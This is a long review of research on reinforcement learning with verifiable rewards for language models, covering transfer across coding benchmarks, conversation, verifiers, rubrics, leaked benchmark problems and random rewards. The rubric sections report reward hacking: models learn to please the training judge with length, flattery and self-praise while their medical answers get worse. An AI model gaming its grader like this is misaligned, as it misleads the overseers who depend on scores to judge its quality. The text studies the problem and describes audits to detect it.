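### Gains across many coding tasks

The strongest models may differ from the seven that Shibaev and colleagues tested. Their developers train them on many kinds of work, and new versions tend to improve at many programming tasks together. Shibaev and colleagues accept this, and their results support it. On the Django tasks, without agent tools, GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.1 by 8 points at writing methods, 13 at completing them and 18 at repairing them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved less evenly over Gemini 2.5 Pro, gaining 27 points at completing methods but losing 7 at repairing them.

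Such comparisons suggest that coding scores can track a wider skill from one generation of models to the next. They do not show what verifiable rewards contributed, because much else changes between versions. An experiment that changes only the training is more informative. In one such experiment, reported in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. They tested it on six outside benchmarks and found broad gains.

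| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, have the same formats as the training tasks. DeepSWE requires larger features, and the later versions of Terminal-Bench have harder tasks. Only SWE-Marathon, which requires complete systems that take hours to build, has no counterpart in the training. The researchers ran each benchmark once, and some gains rest on few tasks, such as the rise from one to five out of 20 on SWE-Marathon. Across all the benchmarks, however, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). It also holds for the benchmarks that appeared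 after the researchers collected the training data (p = 0.004), which makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation.

Unlike the all-or-nothing reward used for DeepSWE-Preview, this one gave partial credit. A patch that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, but one that broke any existing feature covered by the tests scored 0, even if it met all 12. Partial credit helps on hard problems. If a model has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts will fail about two-thirds of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then provides no training signal. The penalty for breaking features made the reward directly measure a quality that maintainers care about.

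Mehta and colleagues compared how the model worked before and after training. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model placed them correctly and passed all 137. In other tasks, the trained model wrote tests from the specification instead of from its own solution and, before editing, noted what it had to leave unchanged. The researchers conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. Most of these examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they can't show how common the new habits are.

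These results may be consistent with the Django experiment. All six outside benchmarks require a model to work as an agent, so habits such as checking every requirement and running tests can carry over from one to another. Those habits matter less in the test by Shibaev and colleagues, who removed the tools and asked for short methods. Kimi's size and the variety of its training tasks may also have helped. Mehta and colleagues found transfer beyond a single benchmark, but programs grade all six, and their employer, Surge AI, built the training tasks. Maintainers could review Kimi's patches from before and after training, without knowing which were which, to test whether the gain extends to qualities that tests don't measure.

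## Conversation: changing the reward and the prompts separately

Conversation usually has neither an answer key nor a set of tests, unlike the tasks in the mathematics and coding studies. A teacher who asks for help planning a science project could get many good responses, and no program can check them against a stored answer. Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics problems with a verifier, and conversational models on chat prompts (requests that people type to an assistant) with a reward model. A difference between the two kinds of model could therefore come from the prompts or from the reward.

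Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, changed the reward and the prompts one at a time. Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, on 5,000 prompts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on mixed subjects (mostly science and engineering) or chat. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model, which never saw a reference answer. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so no run could combine them with a verifier.

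The researchers measured conversation with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is a win rate. AlpacaEval's win rate is adjusted for length because AI judges tend to prefer longer responses. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
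| Base model | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation a great deal, but the improvement levelled off far below what chat training achieved. The AlpacaEval score was 27.2% after five passes through the problems, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen. With mixed subjects, the score was still rising at the end, so a longer run might have raised it further. Much more verifiable training did not help, however. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on about 230,000 verifiable questions, 46 times as many, and their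 model scored 30.3% when Yin and colleagues tested it.

The prompts account for more of the gap than the reward does. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same mathematics problems added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then replacing those problems with chat prompts added another 26.9. Changing the reward mattered more on the mixed subjects, where it added 12.7 points, probably because responses to those questions can differ in more than the final answer. A verifier therefore limits training in two ways, because it scores only the final answer and works only on questions that have one.

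### What the conversation scores measure

Part of the improvement from mathematics training probably has little to do with conversation. On Arena-Hard, the base model hit the length limit in 25.6% of its responses, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with the verifier. Learning to finish a response would raise the win rate on almost any request. Yin and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to act as an assistant. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. This suggests that mathematics training mainly taught the base model to respond like an assistant.

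The same caution applies to the programming gain. The base model scored 58.5% on HumanEval, then 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems and 81.1% after five. The model can't have forgotten how to program and then relearned it so quickly. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how fast each run learned the response format, so some of the final gain may also come from learning the format.

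The chat-trained model still leads when scores are adjusted for response length and formatting. Its median response on AlpacaEval had 729 tokens, against roughly 440 for the models trained with a verifier, but the AlpacaEval score already adjusts for length. On a version of Arena-Hard that also discounts formatting such as headings and lists, the chat-trained model scored 77.0% and the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 62.8%, almost the same gap as without this adjustment.

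The chat-trained model scored higher than the model trained on mathematics with a verifier under both judges, but its lead was smaller under the second. With the main judge, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, it led by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval and 15.2 on Arena-Hard. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses, the leads fell to 13.0 and 7.7 points, both still well outside the margin of error.

Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods now applies to the other side of the comparison. The judges in these benchmarks, like the reward model, are meant to predict which response people prefer. Chat training with a reward model therefore prepares a model for AlpacaEval in the way that answer-checking prepares it for MATH500. No people rated the responses, so it is unclear how much of the lead users would notice. (A later section asks whether AI-judged benchmarks correlate with the rest.)

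### Mathematics gains without an answer key

Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points without checking any answers against a key, nearly as much as the 8.2 points gained from training on mathematics problems with a verifier. One explanation is that chat training elicited ability the model already had, which almost any sensible training might do. Yin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a strong reward model gives higher scores to correct answers and good reasoning and so works as an unofficial verifier.

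The second explanation may hold for the run that used the reward model on mathematics problems. It is less convincing for chat, because only 4.4% of the chat prompts (about 220 of 5,000) concerned mathematics or statistics. The speed of the gain also favours elicitation. After one pass through the chat prompts, the MATH500 score had already risen to 77.2%, a gain of 5.6 points out of the eventual 7.6.

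Training on fewer chat prompts gave a similar picture.

| Chat prompts | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 34.8 |
| 3,000 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 46.4 |
| 5,000 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The model made most of its gain in mathematics and all of its gain in programming with 1,000 prompts, but its conversation score kept rising as the researchers added more prompts. Because they kept the number of passes fixed, larger prompt sets also meant more updates to the model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more prompts from that of longer training. Either way, the model needed much more training to converse well than to reach its mathematics score.

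Yin and colleagues argue that the gain reflects better reasoning, because answers with correct reasoning but faulty formatting were rare even in the base model (1.8%), and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. But they counted degenerate responses, such as repeating a few characters or restating the problem, as reasoning errors. A model that stops producing these will appear to reason better even if its arguments are no sounder.

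Other work also points towards elicitation. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained finished Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off and found that they drifted towards the thinking mode they already had. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the internal change in that direction was 56% as large as the full difference between the modes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that verifiable rewards change a model's outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The next section covers experiments with random rewards and repeated sampling, which test the idea more directly.

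A verifier may still help with the hardest problems. On the AIME contests from 2024 to 2026, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier averaged 14.3%, and the chat-trained model 11.7%. That 2.6-point difference is small, though, compared with the 1.5-point gap between two runs of another configuration with different random seeds, which scored 14.4% and 12.9%.

These results weaken the case that a rise in MATH500 scores reflects a rise in general ability. Yin and colleagues trained eight versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in a single stage, including some on mixtures of prompts. All eight scored between 77.6% and 81.0% on MATH500, but their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%, so a reader could not tell from the MATH500 scores alone which version was best at conversation and which was worst.

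Developers can train one model in both skills. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2% on MATH500, 48.8% on AlpacaEval and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. Companies also combine the methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a training system that uses verifiers for checkable tasks and, for the rest, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The plateau is therefore a limit on verifiable rewards used alone. Yin and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters that gave single responses with no separate thinking stage.

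### Does the reasoning itself help?

Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, tested how much a model's written reasoning contributes to answers on general questions. They had one model write the reasoning and gave it to another model, which wrote only the final answer. If the quality of an answer depends mostly on the reasoning, a weak model should answer well when given a strong model's reasoning.

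The models were finished versions of Qwen3 in three sizes. The table shows results for the smallest and largest on AlpacaEval and on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Reasoning written by | Answer written by | MATH accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model | 1.7B model | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B model | 1.7B model | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.7B model | 8B model | 66.0 | 61.2 |
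| 8B model | 8B model | 83.5 | 67.7 |

On MATH, the result depended almost entirely on the reasoning. This is unsurprising because reasoning about a mathematics problem normally ends with the solution, which the second model only has to copy. On AlpacaEval, better reasoning raised the small model's win rate by 10.6 points, but using the large model instead of the small one to write the answer raised the win rate by 15.2 points. Good reasoning helps with general questions, but less than with mathematics.

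The experiment does not establish the claim in the paper's title. It compares models of different sizes, which differ in knowledge and writing ability, rather than one model before and after verifiable-reward training. None of the main experiments trains a model on verifiable tasks and then tests its reasoning on general questions. They do show that better reasoning text influences answers to general questions less than answers to mathematics problems, so even a real improvement in reasoning would raise conversation scores less than mathematics scores.

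Li and colleagues also trained models directly on general questions, using a reward model. They then had the original model write answers from the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model write answers from the original model's reasoning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training raised the average reward by 0.0340, from 0.1842 to 0.2182. Using only the trained model's reasoning produced 0.0007 of this gain, while using only its answering produced 0.0306. The model had learned to write answers that the reward model scored higher, while its reasoning stayed about as useful as before. In two models from other families, the reasoning improved more, but answering still contributed the larger share of the gain.

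Verifiable training on MATH raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.2%. The new reasoning alone raised it to 62.6%, and the new answering with the old reasoning raised it to 62.5%. Li and colleagues call the thinking process "the decisive engine" of this gain, but their figures are less clear, since the two changes had nearly equal effects. On general questions, by contrast, the new reasoning added almost nothing.

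Their explanation is that a model earns no reward on a mathematics problem without sound reasoning, whereas on a general question it can earn more by improving only the final wording. The claim about mathematics is too strong, because correct answers often come with flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also disputes it, although it finds that on some tasks, such as advanced geometry, verifiable rewards tend to produce calculations that a reader can check and that affect the answer.

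The second half has some support from a method that Li and colleagues designed to prevent the shortcut. Training first adjusts only the reasoning, so the model can't raise its reward by rewording its answer, and then adjusts both. When the original model wrote the answers, reasoning from this method beat reasoning from ordinary training in 68.2% of comparisons. The fully trained model won 59.2%. Training can therefore improve reasoning about general questions, provided the reward depends on that reasoning.

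### Checking answers in more subjects

If verifiable rewards are limited to what programs can check, developers can try to expand what programs can check. Rules can't verify many questions, even in subjects with definite answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in its collection of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. For questions from many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

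A common solution is a model verifier, a language model that checks whether an answer means the same as the reference. In one physics question from Ma and colleagues' data, the reference answer was "4.9 J". A model answered "4.9 N·m", which is the same amount of energy, but the rule-based verifier marked it wrong. Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to handle such cases. Among 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, the rule-based verifier accepted 22.2% and the new one accepted 78.7%. This comparison favours the new verifier because it was trained on Gemini's judgements, and it doesn't measure how often either verifier accepts wrong answers.

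The much better verifier produced only slightly better models. After 120 training steps, the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, was 60.1% with the better verifier and 58.1% with the other. Training on more subjects also had a modest effect on that test. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 47.7% to 56.9%, and training on all subjects raised it to 58.9%. The wider range helped more on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, where the score rose from 26.7% to 29.8% with mathematics alone and to 34.2% with all subjects.

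Training on more subjects thus brought real gains in some knowledge-heavy subjects, but not all. After training on all subjects, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 13 points on MMLU-Pro's history questions but by only 3 on its law questions. Its score on SuperGPQA's law questions went from 29.3% to 29.4%. Hu and colleagues also found little or no gain in law.

Training for longer with a poor grader can make a model worse. Su and colleagues turned college exam questions into questions with free-form answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 100,000 examples. They graded responses with either a model verifier or a rule that gave a reward if the response contained the reference answer word for word. Between 20,000 and 100,000 examples, accuracy on the multi-subject questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier. The larger model that scored these results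 also supplied the judgements used to train the verifier. This may favour the verifier, but it would not explain why accuracy fell with the rule.

Ma and colleagues' training data covers more subjects, but the task is still to reach a known answer. They began with about 5 million web instructions, had a language model pick out questions with short, clearly verifiable answers, and removed those that another model always or never solved, which left 230,000. A law question in such a set asks for something like the name of a doctrine, rather than advice to a client whose case could go either way. The benchmarks that record the gains also use questions with known answers. The model's AlpacaEval score is consistent with this. It scored 30.3%, no better than a model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

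### Using the model's own probabilities

Another approach uses no verifier. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly to maximize the probability of the reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) developed a related reward in *RLPR*. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, the program replaces that answer with the reference answer, and the model calculates the probability of each reference token. The reward is based on these probabilities because good reasoning should make the right answer more probable.

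The way these probabilities are combined matters. Suppose the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.18. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the result jumps to 0.32, though the model still finds that token very unlikely. The ordinary average hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues use the average because a single unusual word, such as a synonym, would otherwise dominate the reward. They then subtract the average probability of the reference answer when the model does no reasoning:

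reward = average probability with reasoning − average probability without reasoning

If the result is negative, the reward is zero. An answer that the model can easily guess from the question alone therefore earns little reward.

The researchers checked the reward against responses to 50 general questions that people had marked right or wrong. They calculated how often each method ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. A rule-based verifier scored 0.61, Ma and colleagues' verifier scored 0.69, and the probability reward scored higher than both. The effect on the trained model was again smaller. Over four general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.9% before training, 54.7% after training with rules and 56.1% after training with the probability reward. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 63.0% to 78.0% even though the researchers had removed the mathematics problems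 from the training data, which is further evidence that many kinds of training bring out the same mathematical ability.

This method and successors such as *GeneralThinker* (2026) can grade answers that no rule could parse, but they depend even more closely on a reference answer. That is reasonable for a physics problem, but for a short story it would reward a model for making one particular story likely, even though many others would be just as good. *DARL* reports that methods of this kind tend to overfit to the reference answers and reduce the variety of a model's responses, especially in writing.

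### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, so the response does not have to match a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from a reference answer and sorts the criteria into essential points, important points, optional points and common pitfalls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as the combined weight of the good points a response includes and the pitfalls it avoids, divided by the total weight.

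Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for explaining the likely cause and 2 for not recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A response that advises urgent care and recommends no drug, but doesn't explain the cause, scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. Rubrics extend training to open-ended work such as advice and explanation, and they can be used with a verifier or in place of one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

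Like a reward model, however, the judge can make mistakes that invite reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as an equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The judge's bias includes giving higher scores to responses that are long, that flatter the user, or that vouch for their own quality. Training raises the judge's score, but it can do so by adding these features instead of improving the responses. In Messick's terms, the training then increases construct-irrelevant variance.

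*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a severe case in training for medical consultations. Judges from two other model families compared responses from the trained and untrained models without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other in nearly all of them. The researchers also compared how a judge from the same family as the training judge and an outside judge applied criteria written by physicians. Before training, about a quarter of all criteria were accepted by the same-family judge but rejected by the outside judge. After training, nearly half were.

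*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes tracking this disagreement throughout training by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 steps. If one judge is simply stricter, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap means the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores specifically. This is a version of Koretz's audit test, but the stronger judge can also be wrong.

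Yin and colleagues ran a similar check with a second judge, though only at the end of training, and the model trained with a reward model kept its lead. Rewards for open-ended work can therefore train parts of a skill that answer-checking leaves out, as they seem to have done for conversation. But the medical case shows that they can also make the work worse while the training score rises, so a high score from the judge used in training is poor evidence that the skill has broadened.

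## Mathematics scores measured again: attempts, leaked problems and random rewards

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training on chat raised a model's MATH500 score nearly as much as training on mathematics did. It therefore makes sense to check the size and cause of a gain before asking whether it is narrow. A higher score can reflect the test conditions, problems the model saw in pretraining, skill it already had, or new skill.

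### Published models under matched conditions

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-ran published models with the same answer-checking program, family of prompts and sampling settings. They estimated pass@1 by averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. The table compares their AIME 2024 scores, in percent, with those the models' developers reported.

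| Model | Reported | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

The contest has 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Open-RS3's reported score equals 14 correct answers. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points. Developers also used different prompts, versions of the problem set and rules for combining attempts. Across the 14 comparisons the researchers list, which include other benchmarks, re-running the tests lowered eight scores and raised six, and the median change was a fall of 1.3 points.

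The four models with 1.5 billion parameters all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 31.2% in the re-run. Open-RS3 scored 0.2 points lower than that, STILL-3 scored 0.3 points higher, DeepScaleR 7.4 higher and the Nemotron model 14.5 higher. The apparent gains of Open-RS3 and STILL-3 therefore came almost entirely from factors other than mathematical ability, while DeepScaleR and the Nemotron model did get better at AIME problems.

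In Hu and colleagues' study, Open-RS3 did poorly on knowledge-intensive benchmarks and did not improve at law or medicine. But in the re-run, it averaged 49.0% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for its starting model. Because Open-RS3 had no gain in mathematics to transfer, its results in law and medicine are not evidence that mathematical skill fails to transfer to other subjects.

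Test conditions can affect scores more than training does. When Tu and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, its AIME 2024 score rose from 21.9% to 72.4% without any change to the model's weights. This gain came entirely from elicitation, and it was larger than any training gain they measured for the small models. A developer who compares a trained model that reasons at length with a starting model that answers briefly will credit the training with much of this difference.

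### Leaked problems

Matched conditions do not help if the model has already been trained on the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) devised a test for this, which Tu and colleagues later applied to more models. The researchers give a model only the first part of a problem, let it continue, and check whether it reproduces the missing words exactly and whether it gives the correct answer.

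One MATH500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, wrote a different question, about divisors.

The next table gives Tu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percentages. The first row shows the model's ordinary pass@1 for comparison.

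| Text shown | MATH500: answer | MATH500: wording | AIME 2024: answer | AIME 2024: wording | AIME 2025: answer | AIME 2025: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.7 | – | 15.6 | – | 6.6 | – |
| 80% | 58.0 | 61.6 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 44.4 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 29.2 | 25.4 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Part of the fall from 58% on MATH500 to 0% on AIME 2025 reflects the difficulty of the AIME problems. The model solves only 6.6% of them even when it can read them in full, so it had few correct answers to lose when part of the text was removed. AIME 2024 is a better comparison because it is the same contest one year earlier. On those problems, the model did as well with 40% of the text as with all of it, which makes sense only if it was recalling them. From that much text, it could also complete 30% of the 2024 problems word for word, but none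 of the 2025 problems, which appeared after Alibaba released the model.

A general ability to finish sentences would not explain this pattern. Given the first 80% of each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions, while a Llama model completed 19.9%. Given the same share of each MATH500 problem, the Llama model answered only 2.8% correctly.

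The test can miss leaks because a model may have trained on a reworded or translated version of a problem, or on its solution, without being able to reproduce the benchmark's wording. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not detect overlap in meaning and can't establish how much of a benchmark was in the training data. The test can also indicate a leak where there is none if the missing words are easy to guess. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama3.1-8B completed 10% of AIME 2025 problems from 80% of the text, probably because contest problems often end in stock phrases. With 60% of the text, it completed none.

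Leaked problems raise the starting score as well as the final one, so a leak alone doesn't explain a gain, but it does make some benchmarks poor evidence of improved mathematical ability. Qwen3-14B-Base, the starting model in Huan and colleagues' experiment, answered 58.2% of MATH500 problems when given only 80% of each problem's text, but none from AIME 2025. Better recall could therefore account for part of their RL model's gain on MATH500, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 9.3% to 38.0% on AIME 2025.

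### Rewards without information

Recall may also explain part of a strange result from June 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They reported these gains on MATH500, in percentage points.

| What earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | +27.1 |
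| The correct answer, with a single training problem | +26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Chance | +21.4 |
| The required answer format | +13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model new mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

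Much of the apparent gain from random rewards comes from a low starting score for the untrained model. Shao and colleagues measured that score at 49.4%, and training raised it to 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. When Tu and colleagues re-ran the same untrained model, it scored 67.7% on problems from MATH. From that baseline, random rewards would have added about 3 points and correct rewards about 11, though these figures are rough because the two groups used different settings. Wu and colleagues also found a low starting score when they repeated the experiment. Putting questions in the standard chat layout substantially lowered the base model's score, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored what it scored without that layout.

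Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), criticize several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting lower scores before training than official or standardized evaluations give. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. By that standard, most of the gain from random rewards is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning a difference in scores that doesn't reflect a difference in mathematical ability.

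Some effect of random rewards on Qwen still needs explaining, because a training signal that averages to zero should not change the model. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to GRPO's cap on how far a token's probability can move in one update. Under random rewards, the ordinary pushes up and down cancel out, leaving a correction at the cap's limits that raises a token's probability if it has fallen too far and lowers it if it has risen too far.

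Wu and colleagues give an example with a cap of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can drift below 0.4 or above 0.6, so it receives corrections in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never receives the downward correction and its probability tends to rise. Random rewards can therefore reinforce what the model was already likely to write, which raises its score if its most likely answers are mostly right.

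Researchers disagree about which inclination matters. For Shao and colleagues it is a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which would make the remaining gain elicitation. Wu and colleagues attribute it to memorized answers. To test their explanation, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. An exact decimal answer is very hard to hit, so they gave partial credit for closeness:

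reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. A tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero. An answer of 9.5 when the correct one is 10 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward. Random rewards produced small, unstable improvements that shrank as the expressions grew longer, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

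Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization, rather than strength in mathematics, explains the MATH500 result. Their experiment does not establish this, because the new task differs from MATH500 in other ways besides being new. They say the model has no strongly preferred next token at many points in a ten-step calculation, so the cap has little to amplify. On MATH500, a model could strongly prefer the correct next tokens because it memorized the problems or because it learned from many similar ones.

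Later studies have not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorization shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Its researchers believe their training data does not overlap with the data Qwen2.5-Math learned from. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias introduced by the cap is too small to carry a signal and that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family.

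In one experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them using random rewards, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction made a sharp difference to final accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the prompts contained no real problems, training can't have worked by rehearsing their answers. This favours elicitation, although a model that starts behaving as if it were solving mathematics problems may also recall more of the ones it has seen.

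### Whether training adds ability

Correct rewards do more than random ones, but they too might only bring out what the model could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as within a base model's reach if the model solved it at least once in 256 attempts.

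An invented example shows why giving a model many attempts at each problem is informative. Suppose a base model faces 100 problems. On each attempt, it has a 15% chance of solving each of 60 problems, a 2% chance for each of another 10, and no chance for the remaining 30. The table shows three possible effects of training.

| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2 | 69.9 |
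| The 60 problems rise to 45%, and nothing else changes | 27.2 | 69.9 |
| The 60 rise to 45%, but the model no longer solves the 10 | 27.0 | 60.0 |
| The 60 rise to 45%, and 10 unsolved problems rise to 2% | 27.4 | 79.9 |

Pass@1 triples in every case, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Only pass@256 shows whether the set of problems the model can solve has stayed the same, shrunk or grown.

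Yue and colleagues' results fall between the set staying the same and the set shrinking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 | Omni-MATH test: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
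| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The pattern also appeared in programming and in models that other groups had trained. On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed four that its starting model had solved.

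With so many attempts, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so pure guessing would hit a given answer in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support them, since a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. (The next section covers scores that require sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.)

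For these models, most of the gain in pass@1 comes from eliciting abilities they already had. The fall in pass@256 is a kind of narrowing in the range of short-answer problems the models can solve, but it does not show whether proofs or other mathematical skills changed.

GRPO makes such a result likely because a problem contributes nothing to training when every attempt at it fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits, and argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training, can move those limits.

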